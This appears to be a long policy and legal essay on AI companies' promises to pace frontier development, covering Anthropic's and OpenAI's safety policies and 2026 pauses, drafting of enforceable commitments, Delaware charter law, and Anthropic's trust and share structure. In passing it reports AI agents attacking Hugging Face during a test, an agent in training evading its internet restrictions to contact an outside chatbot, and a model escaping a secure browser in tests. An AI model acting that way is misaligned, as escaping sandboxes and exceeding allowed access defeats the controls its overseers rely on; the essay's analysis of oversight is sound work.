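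Restrictions on release cost a company revenue, and the US government has already caused some. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, thinks companies could withhold new abilities from the public but that research itself is unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, a release ban would leave a large gap, because it would not cover tests, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, or the use of an unreleased model to build the next one.

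A waiting period addresses this gap. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

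In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add 12 weeks in total. The wait that Amodei wants from Congress would add 12 to 18 months over six generations, which is at least close to the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström would not be satisfied with that either, because he thinks the companies need to stop.

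Stopping training is the heaviest duty, and a drafter has to specify which training it covers. Developers first pretrain a model on huge amounts of data, then improve it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. A company could halt one stage and continue the other, or run many small experiments instead of a large one.

### Rules, standards and cases nobody foresaw

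A clause can fix its content in advance, which lawyers call a rule, or leave it to someone's later judgment, which they call a standard. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), argued that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so a detailed rule is worth the effort when the same situation comes up often.

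Frontier training runs are rare and differ from one another, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours standards over rules. But a standard such as "keep the risk acceptable" only works if the person who applies it is independent. If a company judges its own compliance, a rule has the advantage that outsiders can see when the company breaks it. The best compromise may be a rule for when work must stop and a standard, applied by an outsider, for when it can resume.

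Even a long list of rules will have gaps. The economist Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize in 2016 for work on contracts, showed why it matters so much who has the right to decide in cases a contract doesn't cover. The parties cannot describe every future event, so whoever holds that right controls the outcome in those cases.

The safety policies had gaps of this kind. Anthropic left its later safety levels largely undefined because it couldn't yet say what safeguards such models would need. OpenAI's policy reserved its strictest duties for "Critical" models, but models it considered less dangerous carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Astra, the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, was not involved.

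Every candidate for decision-maker faces objections. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) opposes leaving the choice to Amodei, whose company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's article that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest. An evaluator whom the company pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. Dividing the power helps. One body could appoint the evaluator, another could hear appeals, and the company would have no vote on either.

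The drafter should also specify what happens if no one makes a decision in time. OpenAI adopted a good rule for this in August. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The same default would suit a clause on releases or training, where a slow or underfunded evaluator could miss a deadline.

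### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

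Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an exception that was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the start. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. A footnote had made the whole promise conditional, though many readers still took it as binding.

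Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic still commits on its own to some safeguards, such as its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It now only recommends stricter measures, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, for the whole industry.

The default has changed as a result. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Often nobody knows what the rivals are doing, and the new default then favours carrying on, where the old one favoured caution.

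Anthropic gave three reasons: the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the strictest level of security for AI models "currently not possible". It also argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. A company also has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so obliges it to take costly measures.

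Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that the company has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it itself finds reasonable. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because the old promise would have made such a release embarrassing. They also point to commitments it could easily have made alone, such as requiring a board vote before releasing any model above a given capability level. On balance, they still prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not have kept.

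Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. His account of the text is fair, but it concedes the critics' main point. By May 2026 Anthropic had issued eight versions of the policy in under three years. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

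Some later changes gave outsiders more power. A version from April 2026 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. But the company can rewrite this provision too.

### How OpenAI applied its policy to Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", it also needs such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

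A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI first tested Astra on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, and the model scored 100%. The company suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a secure browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

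On 7 August, before it had finished these tests, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all uses of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

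The framework affected what OpenAI did, and more quickly than most statutes could have. But the company chose the tests, interpreted them and decided that an 8.5% failure rate was tolerable once it had added other safeguards. The framework gives no number for a "sufficiently" small risk, so an outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI followed it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause had a different cause, the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It restored some work quickly under tighter controls, but the largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments stayed on hold longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical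 capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research. The new monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

In late September OpenAI paused work again after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company halted all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

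Anthropic paused some riskier RL training for several weeks in the summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It took a larger step in November. Freedom Bunker reports that the company delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from that month to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It has also suspended the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was too slow.

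The companies made these decisions themselves, at real cost. Anthropic's delay is the better evidence for voluntary action because, on Amodei's account, no particular incident forced it, and because the company had already removed its promise to pause. A company can evidently slow down without a written duty to do so. But Anthropic has published no test that its security or alignment must pass before pretraining begins, so outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether it stopped waiting because the work was done or because a rival was catching up.

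The pauses are also weak evidence about longer ones. OpenAI's two weeks were short enough for the company to make up much of the lost time, and a year-long pause would be a different decision. Anthropic's caution did not spread to every company. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to wait.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Many people inside the companies think that no developer can slow down much alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each does better by not holding back. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated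 AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea into three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that includes China. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. The agreement among developers needs government support, partly because competition law may forbid some of it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance.

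A promise to slow down if others do is useful because it assures rivals that they won't fall behind by agreeing. But if Anthropic and OpenAI each wait for the other, both can keep their promises without slowing down. Many treaties avoid this by entering into force only once enough states have ratified, and then for all of those states at the same time. Companies could do the same by replacing a vague condition such as "if the industry slows down" with a clause that specifies the developers whose agreement is needed, a date, and who confirms that the condition has been met.

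Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, so none had to commit before the others (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards embedded evaluators. But its pledges on audits and oversight are light duties, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

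Anthropic's statements on acting alone are hard to reconcile. As Mowshowitz reads its October prospectus, the company will slow down only with the rest of the industry, and its core business plan is to automate AI research because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. When the shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei said that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times reports.

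The delay he announced 11 days later shows that Anthropic will do something alone. But the two statements are consistent only because "pace" has no fixed meaning. A six-week delay counts as pacing, and a six-day delay might too. The statements would do little to help an investor judge how much growth the company would give up for safety, or to help a citizen hold it to its word.

### Rewriting a weak clause

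Both clauses below are the author's own illustrations and do not come from any company or law. The weak one is close to what Amodei said at the listing:

> The company will pace the development of its most capable models so that it can be confident of their safety.

The stronger version is longer because it has to replace "pace" and "confident" with things that an outsider can check:

> 1. This clause covers every model the company trains with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any other model the evaluator names in writing.
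> 2. Once a model exceeds this total, the company shall not release it, or use it in research on more capable models, until at least 90 days after training ends.
> 3. The ban then continues until the evaluator certifies that the model has passed the tests in the annex.
> 4. The appointing body chooses the evaluator. The company pays the evaluator, provides the access listed in the annex and may not dismiss the evaluator or edit the findings.
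> 5. The evaluator may add tests. Any other change to this clause or its annex requires six months' notice and the appointing body's consent.

| Question | Weak clause | Stronger clause |
|---|---|---|
| What does it require? | Nothing definite | No release and no use in capability research for at least 90 days |
| What triggers it? | The company's own doubts | A compute total, or a written notice from the evaluator |
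| Who can enforce it? | Normally nobody outside the company | The evaluator can prolong the ban; the right to sue depends on the instrument |
| Who can change it, and by what vote? | The company, by whatever process it chooses | The company and the appointing body together, after six months |

The ban begins during training because a company could otherwise delay declaring a model finished and use it in the meantime. The evaluator can designate models below the compute threshold because the threshold will become outdated. The word "research" still leaves a loophole, since work on making a model follow instructions better can count as safety research and also make the model more capable. The annex would therefore have to let the evaluator rule on doubtful cases.

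Who can enforce a commitment depends on the legal instrument as well as the wording. A statute could let an attorney general sue, whereas under a charter normally only the company and its shareholders could. A charter might also have to give the appointing body a special voting share, since directors and shareholders can usually amend a charter by vote.

If only one company adopted this clause, it would take a serious commercial risk. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days could lose most of its lead. If Congress imposed the same wait on all of them, none would lose ground to another American developer, but Chinese companies, which he says are usually six to 12 months behind, would get closer.

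## Writing a safety commitment into a corporate charter

A company can put a limit such as the 90-day ban into its charter much faster than a legislature could enact it. After the board proposes an amendment, Delaware law requires ten days' notice before the shareholders vote, and the amendment takes effect when the company files it with the state. A listed company also has to send its investors a formal proxy statement, so two or three months is a fair guess for the whole process, compared with the year California needed for its frontier AI law. But directors and shareholders can delete a charter clause as quickly as they added it, and a court can enforce a clause only if it is clear about what it forbids.

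### Purpose and balancing

Under section 102 of the Delaware Code, a charter that allows "any lawful act or activity" lets the company pursue any lawful business "except for express limitations, if any". Section 362, in the code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires public benefit corporations (PBCs) to be more specific and name at least one public benefit in the charter. The benefit can be a reduction of negative effects on people other than shareholders, so lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe would qualify. Anthropic's charter names a broader benefit, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

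A purpose that broad rarely settles a decision about a particular model. Directors could cite it to justify either releasing the model to speed up medical research or holding it back to prevent an accident. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, and so may not ask the right questions about how to measure the benefit.

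Section 365 requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the named benefit, but it assigns no weights to them. A decision meets this requirement if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Suppose a board reads that a new model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, compares this with the expected revenue and medical benefits, and votes to release it. A judge who thought the risk far too high might still have to uphold the vote. Owning stock in the company, even a lot of it, does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

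The duty mostly protects boards that want to be careful. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a PBC, the directors could have weighed other interests. But a PBC's board can also choose to move fast, because the public can't hold it to account. Even in a PBC, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic gave this lack of public accountability as a reason for creating its trust.

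A drafter can strengthen the duty to balance interests by exposing directors to damages for breaching it. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests properly has not, by that failure alone, acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter could provide that such a failure does count as disloyalty or bad faith, and it can't shield directors from damages for either. Good candidates might refuse to join such a board, so it would be wiser to limit this liability to knowing breaches of a specific safety clause.

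Reporting is easier to improve. Section 366 requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years covering its objectives, measures of progress and results. Many other states require more, such as annual public reports and outside evaluations, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020). A Delaware charter can add such requirements, so an AI company could promise an annual public statement with a safety evaluator's certificate attached, at little cost to its investors.

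### Limits on the board's decisions

Under sections 102 and 141 of the Delaware Code, a charter can limit the board through voting rules. On a board of seven, four directors normally make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three directors could approve a training run. If the charter required five votes for any run above a stated size, any three directors could block one. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others on particular matters, so a safety director with seven votes on large training runs could outvote the other six together.

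A safety committee is useful only if the board can't ignore or abolish it. A board can create or dissolve a committee by resolution. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A committee created by the charter would last until the shareholders amended the charter. The charter could also specify who may sit on the committee and forbid releases without its approval.

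The charter can also require the company to give notice, for example by telling an outside evaluator 60 days before a large training run begins. Notice alone doesn't stop a run, but it lets the evaluator object beforehand, when an objection is much more useful than afterward.

Section 102(d) lets most charter clauses depend on outside events, so a share could have no veto in ordinary times and gain one when an evaluator reports a dangerous ability. But the clause that shields directors from damages can't depend on outside events. If directors are to lose that shield for breaking a safety rule, the drafter has to define the exception in the charter itself.

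### Could a charter forbid training?

Delaware law appears to let a charter forbid a company to train or release models above a stated threshold. Section 102 allows a charter to limit the corporation's own powers, and nothing in Delaware law obliges a company to train a model. Some charters already give outsiders a veto over business decisions. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, a Delaware company, in June 2025, the American government received a "golden share", and U.S. Steel now needs the government's consent to close certain plants or move its headquarters. A charter could use the same technique to give an outsider a veto over training runs.

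No large AI developer has announced such a ban. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found the company's earlier charter standard apart from a few provisions. Press accounts of Anthropic's governance since its listing describe voting rights and a public purpose, but no limit on training.

Directors would object that a charter is too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. If Anthropic's often-revised safety policy had been in its charter, each revision would have needed a shareholder vote, and a badly chosen threshold could have stopped harmless work for months. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of the charter, but a weaker objection to a charter that only fixes who decides and what the company must do until they decide.

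Investors would object to the cost. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A ban would require it to do so. It would also give an evaluator that bears none of the losses power over a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A rival could buy stock in the company and sue to keep its model off the market, though courts can reject a plaintiff who doesn't fairly represent the other shareholders.

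A company would lose the most from the ban if its rivals carried on without a limit, and section 102(d) offers a partial solution. The company could adopt the ban now but make it take effect only once named competitors have adopted equivalent clauses and an independent body has confirmed this. Until then, the company would lose little, and its rivals could read the exact terms in a public filing. Lawyers would first have to check the plan against competition law, since it amounts to rivals agreeing to hold back their products.

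### Special voting shares and purpose trusts

A safety clause needs someone with both the right and the will to defend it. A charter can create a special voting share that carries the right to elect directors, to veto particular decisions, or both. A veto works faster, because the company has to wait until the holder of the share agrees. Gadinis points out, in an article carried by Boston 25 News, that Anthropic's trust cannot determine the everyday decisions of the company's directors. If the trustees disagree with the directors about releasing a model, they have to go through the effort of removing them, and by then the company may have released it.

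The wording of the ban also matters. Section 242 of the Delaware Code gives a class of shareholders a separate vote only when an amendment changes the number or par value of its shares or harms its "powers, preferences, or special rights". Shareholders of Fox and Snap went to court over the meaning of that phrase after both companies changed their charters to shield officers from damages. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them in 2024 because the right to sue officers belonged to shareholders in general and so was not a special right of one class.

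A general ban on dangerous training might get no more protection than that. If the charter instead forbids such training without the consent of the special share's holder, deleting that provision would take away a right attached to the share, and the holder could veto the deletion.

A person who holds the share could sell it, change their mind or die, so a trust is a safer owner. Ordinary private trusts need identifiable beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court, and "humanity" is too vague to qualify. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which pursue a stated aim and need no beneficiaries. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* revised the rules for them in August 2025. The trust's terms can name an "enforcer", who can sue if the trustees neglect the aim. If nobody is willing to serve as enforcer, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone. By default, a person with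 only a general public interest in the aim can't request that appointment.

The strength of the commitment depends heavily on who can enforce the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design that trust, explains that the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. These enforcers have a clear reason to sue trustees who cost the company money, but much less reason to sue trustees who neglect safety. A drafter who worries about timid trustees should therefore name an outside body, such as a university, as a further enforcer. This would also make the trust harder to weaken, because under the 2025 rules, changing a purpose trust without going to court normally requires every serving enforcer to consent or at least not object.

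### Who can sue, and what a court could order

Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue over the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Both figures still applied in August 2026.

Before its listing, Anthropic expected a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to KSL. At that value, 2% of the company would be $30 billion, while $2 million would be about 0.00013%. If the company is listed, a pension fund could easily hold the required $2 million of stock, and so could 2,000 people with $1,000 each. In an unlisted PBC of the same value, they would need $30 billion. Shareholders of an ordinary corporation face no minimum holding when they sue on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook. In this respect, PBC status makes directors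 harder to sue.

In such suits, the plaintiffs must usually also have owned shares when the directors made the decision. A campaign group would therefore have to buy shares in the company before the release it wanted to challenge.

The people a charter promises to benefit can't sue unless they are also shareholders. Section 365(b) rules out any duty to them based on their interest in the public benefit, and section 367 requires a plaintiff to own shares. This restriction is useful because without it, anyone on Earth could sue a company whose charter promises to benefit humanity.

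Shareholders are in a better position if the charter contains a specific limit. Section 367's minimum holding applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so shareholders should not need it to sue over a plain breach of the limit. The judge would also have an easier question to answer, such as whether the company released the model without the required consent. If the charter denies the company the power to do something, section 124 of the corporation law lets a shareholder ask a court to forbid it. Delaware's attorney general can also go to court to stop a company from doing unauthorised business.

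The Court of Chancery could declare a decision invalid, halt a training run or forbid a release. It can issue temporary orders within days, and in 2022 it set a trial for about three months after Twitter sued to make Musk complete his purchase of the company. Speed is essential because no order can recall a model once the company has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

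Damages would be less useful, because the charter may shield the directors from paying them, and money from a suit on the company's behalf goes to the company, not to the people the model harmed. If the suit concerned only the balancing duty, the court would most likely order the directors to inform themselves properly and decide again.

Shareholders can only sue over a breach if they find out about it. In March 2025, Delaware reduced the range of internal records that shareholders can inspect, which makes a duty to report breaches more important. Linklaters' *Delaware Enacts Additional 2025 Delaware Corporate Law and Alternative Entity Statute Amendments* (2025) explains that the same legislation protects directors, officers and controlling shareholders from liability over certain deals in which they have a personal interest. These protections shouldn't prevent a suit to enforce a specific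 safety clause.

### How a company can get out

Section 242 expressly allows a company to change its purposes. Until 2020, a PBC needed the votes of two thirds of its outstanding stock to become an ordinary corporation. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) reduced this to a majority and made the same change for companies that want to become PBCs (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). The governor signed the bill 41 days after it was introduced, and only one legislator voted against it.

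Shareholders who relied on the statute's two-thirds rule lost its protection without a vote. A PBC can avoid this by writing a two-thirds requirement into its own charter. Section 242 then protects that requirement even if the default rule for PBCs changes.

The 2020 rule still stands. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026), in force since August, did not change the PBC provisions. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2026 Amendments to Delaware Corporate Laws* (2026) lists only one other act that changes the corporation law, and it deals with fees and taxes. Delaware's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in each house to amend the corporation law. Most statutes need less, but the 2020 vote suggests that this requirement won't stop a change that companies want.

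A company can also remove a clause without amending its charter. It can merge into a company with a different charter, or convert into a company incorporated in another state, as Tesla did when it moved to Texas in 2024. Conversion used to require every shareholder's consent, but since 2022 it has by default required only a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The new state's law might protect the safety clause less, or the company might leave the clause out of its new charter.

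A special share's right to vote on charter amendments doesn't automatically cover mergers, conversions or asset sales. In 1998, Delaware's Supreme Court gave Avatex's preferred shareholders a separate vote on a merger that would have ended their rights, because the charter protected them against changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A drafter should use similar words and also list conversions and asset sales, since a model's buyer doesn't have to follow the seller's charter. Even then, the founders could resign and start a new company without the clause, though they would have to leave the models behind.

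### A model set of clauses

The author drafted the clauses below to adapt the 90-day ban to a Delaware charter. A purpose trust with an outside enforcer would hold the special voting share, here called Class S, with no right to dividends.

> 1. Trigger. This article covers any model that the company trains with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any other model that the evaluator names in writing.
> 2. Duty. Without the consent of the Class S share, the company has no power to release a covered model, use it in research on more capable models, or transfer its weights. The company shall hold every entity it controls to the same limits.
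> 3. Decision-maker. The holder of the Class S share appoints the evaluator, and the company pays the evaluator. The holder may consent only when 90 days have passed since training ended and the evaluator has certified that the model passed its tests. The holder's silence counts as refusal.
> 4. Notice. The company shall notify the holder and the evaluator 60 days before it begins a training run that it expects to exceed the FLOP threshold in clause 1. It shall report any breach to them within 24 hours and to the public within 14 days.
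> 5. Amendment. A change to this article requires six months' public notice, the votes of two thirds of the outstanding voting stock, and the consent of the Class S share. The same applies to any merger, conversion, sale or other act that would end or weaken the article.

| Part | Failure it guards against | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, and the threshold misses them | Section 102(d) |
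| Duty | The company uses the model internally, or moves it to a subsidiary or partner | Section 102(b)(1) |
| Decision-maker | The company judges its own model, or releases it because the evaluator missed a deadline | Sections 102(d) and 141(a) |
| Notice | The trust hears of a training run after it has ended, or shareholders never hear of a breach | Section 102(b)(1) |
| Amendment | A bare majority deletes the article, or the company escapes it through a merger or a move to another state | Sections 102(b)(4) and 242(b) |

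The article doesn't forbid training, because the evaluator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. A stricter version could require the trust's consent before training starts. The trustees would have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities and an inspection of the company's security. The stricter version would make sense if people feared that a model could escape or attack other systems during training, as OpenAI's agents did during a test in July.

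Investors would probably object most to the trust's veto over amendments, because the trustees could make a mistake in the article permanent by refusing to correct it. One compromise would be to let the article expire after five years unless the shareholders renewed it. This would limit the damage from a bad clause, but a company that expected the article to lapse could prepare a model for release the day after.

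The veto also gives anyone who wants to remove the limit a reason to target the trustees. If the company could choose or replace them, it could appoint people who would consent to the removal. The trust's terms therefore need as much protection as the charter, including the rules on who appoints the trustees, how long they serve and whether shareholders can overrule them.

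## Anthropic's trust and founder shares as a worked case

Anthropic combines several of these devices. It is a public benefit corporation, a trust holds one special voting share, and the founders hold another. The full arrangement took effect when the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The structure determines who chooses the directors but contains no known rule about particular models, so whether Anthropic holds back a dangerous model depends on who would win a series of votes.

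### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A is on sale to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Economic stake | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
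| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Votes on certain limited matters |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. This stake is meant for the public good, but the fund's shares have no general vote. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

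*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Class T and Class F shares decide different things, so adding their powers together would be a mistake. The founders can't use their 50.1% to choose the trust's directors, and the trust has no vote on ordinary shareholder resolutions.

### What a vote is worth

An investor who bought a tenth of all Class A shares would get 4.99% of the general votes, because Class A as a whole has 49.9%. If every Class A holder voted against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1 to 49.9. When Anthropic issues new Class A shares, the investor's percentage falls, but the founders' share still carries 50.1% of the votes.

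The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express lists between 241 and 245 million for each, about 1.7 billion in total, though the figures include some options and stock awards. The Public Benefit Fund's stake implies that the company has about 17 billion shares (846.8 million ÷ 0.05), so the founders own roughly a tenth. If they could vote all these shares, they would have about 55% of the general votes, or slightly more because Class N doesn't vote.

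Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority directs the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore control 50.1% of the company's general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away as much as 98% and keep the same say over the Class F share. Investors usually dislike it when people control a company in which they own little, but this may help safety, since a founder with a smaller stake would lose less money by delaying a model. But NPR still valued each founder's stake at more than $20 billion after the listing.

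### From the trust to the models

The trust influences Anthropic's models through the board. The trustees elect directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and managers and staff decide how to train and release models.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, published in October by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board before the listing. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled three of its four seats with Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Since the listing, the founders have effectively controlled the three seats that don't belong to the trust.

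When all four of its seats are filled, the trust's side can outvote the other directors 4–3. One of those seats is empty, so the board can split 3–3. Under the October charter the chief executive normally breaks a tie, so the vacancy gives Amodei the deciding vote unless Anthropic changed that rule when it listed.

Some press accounts say that the seventh director also needs a board committee's consent. NPR mentions no such condition, and Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors. If the condition exists, a refusal would presumably leave the seat empty until the trust proposed someone the committee accepted. The committee could therefore deny the trust its majority for months, though it couldn't choose the director itself, so it would be very important who sat on the committee. As a "controlled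 company" under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee, and it told investors that it wouldn't have one.

Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust cannot set the company's strategy or manage its daily business. The trust cannot approve or veto a model. It also cannot dismiss Amodei as chief executive, as NDTV Profit explains, although the directors it elects could. Those directors owe their duties to the company, so they can ignore the trustees' advice. If they do, the trustees' remedy is to replace them.

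The trustees have ways to learn of problems early. They advise management on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Under the October charter, the company also had to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But an ordinary release to customers isn't necessarily a transfer, so the notice requirement might not cover the decision that matters most.

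### Who can remove the trust

The rules for removing the trust have changed more than once. An older charter offered two routes, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). From November 2025, one required the support of founders with 75% of the founders' voting stock, and the other required 85% of the voting power. In the charter Anthropic filed in September 2026, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. That charter allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes. loops assumed that the trust agreement, which wasn't public, contained another way to dissolve the trust.

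Since the listing, dissolving the trust has required the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, NPR reports. Four founders are enough to direct the Class F share, but any one founder can block dissolution. Previously, investors could in theory have reached 85% and removed the trust without the founders.

It is less clear whose votes make up the shareholder majority. If the Class F share counts, the founders already have a majority on their own. But Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, and Mowshowitz both describe an alliance of founders and employees, which suggests that the employees' votes are needed. NPR estimates that the 5,300 employees own $232 billion of equity, so they and the founders together own perhaps a quarter of the company. Their ordinary shares alone would probably not be enough for a majority.

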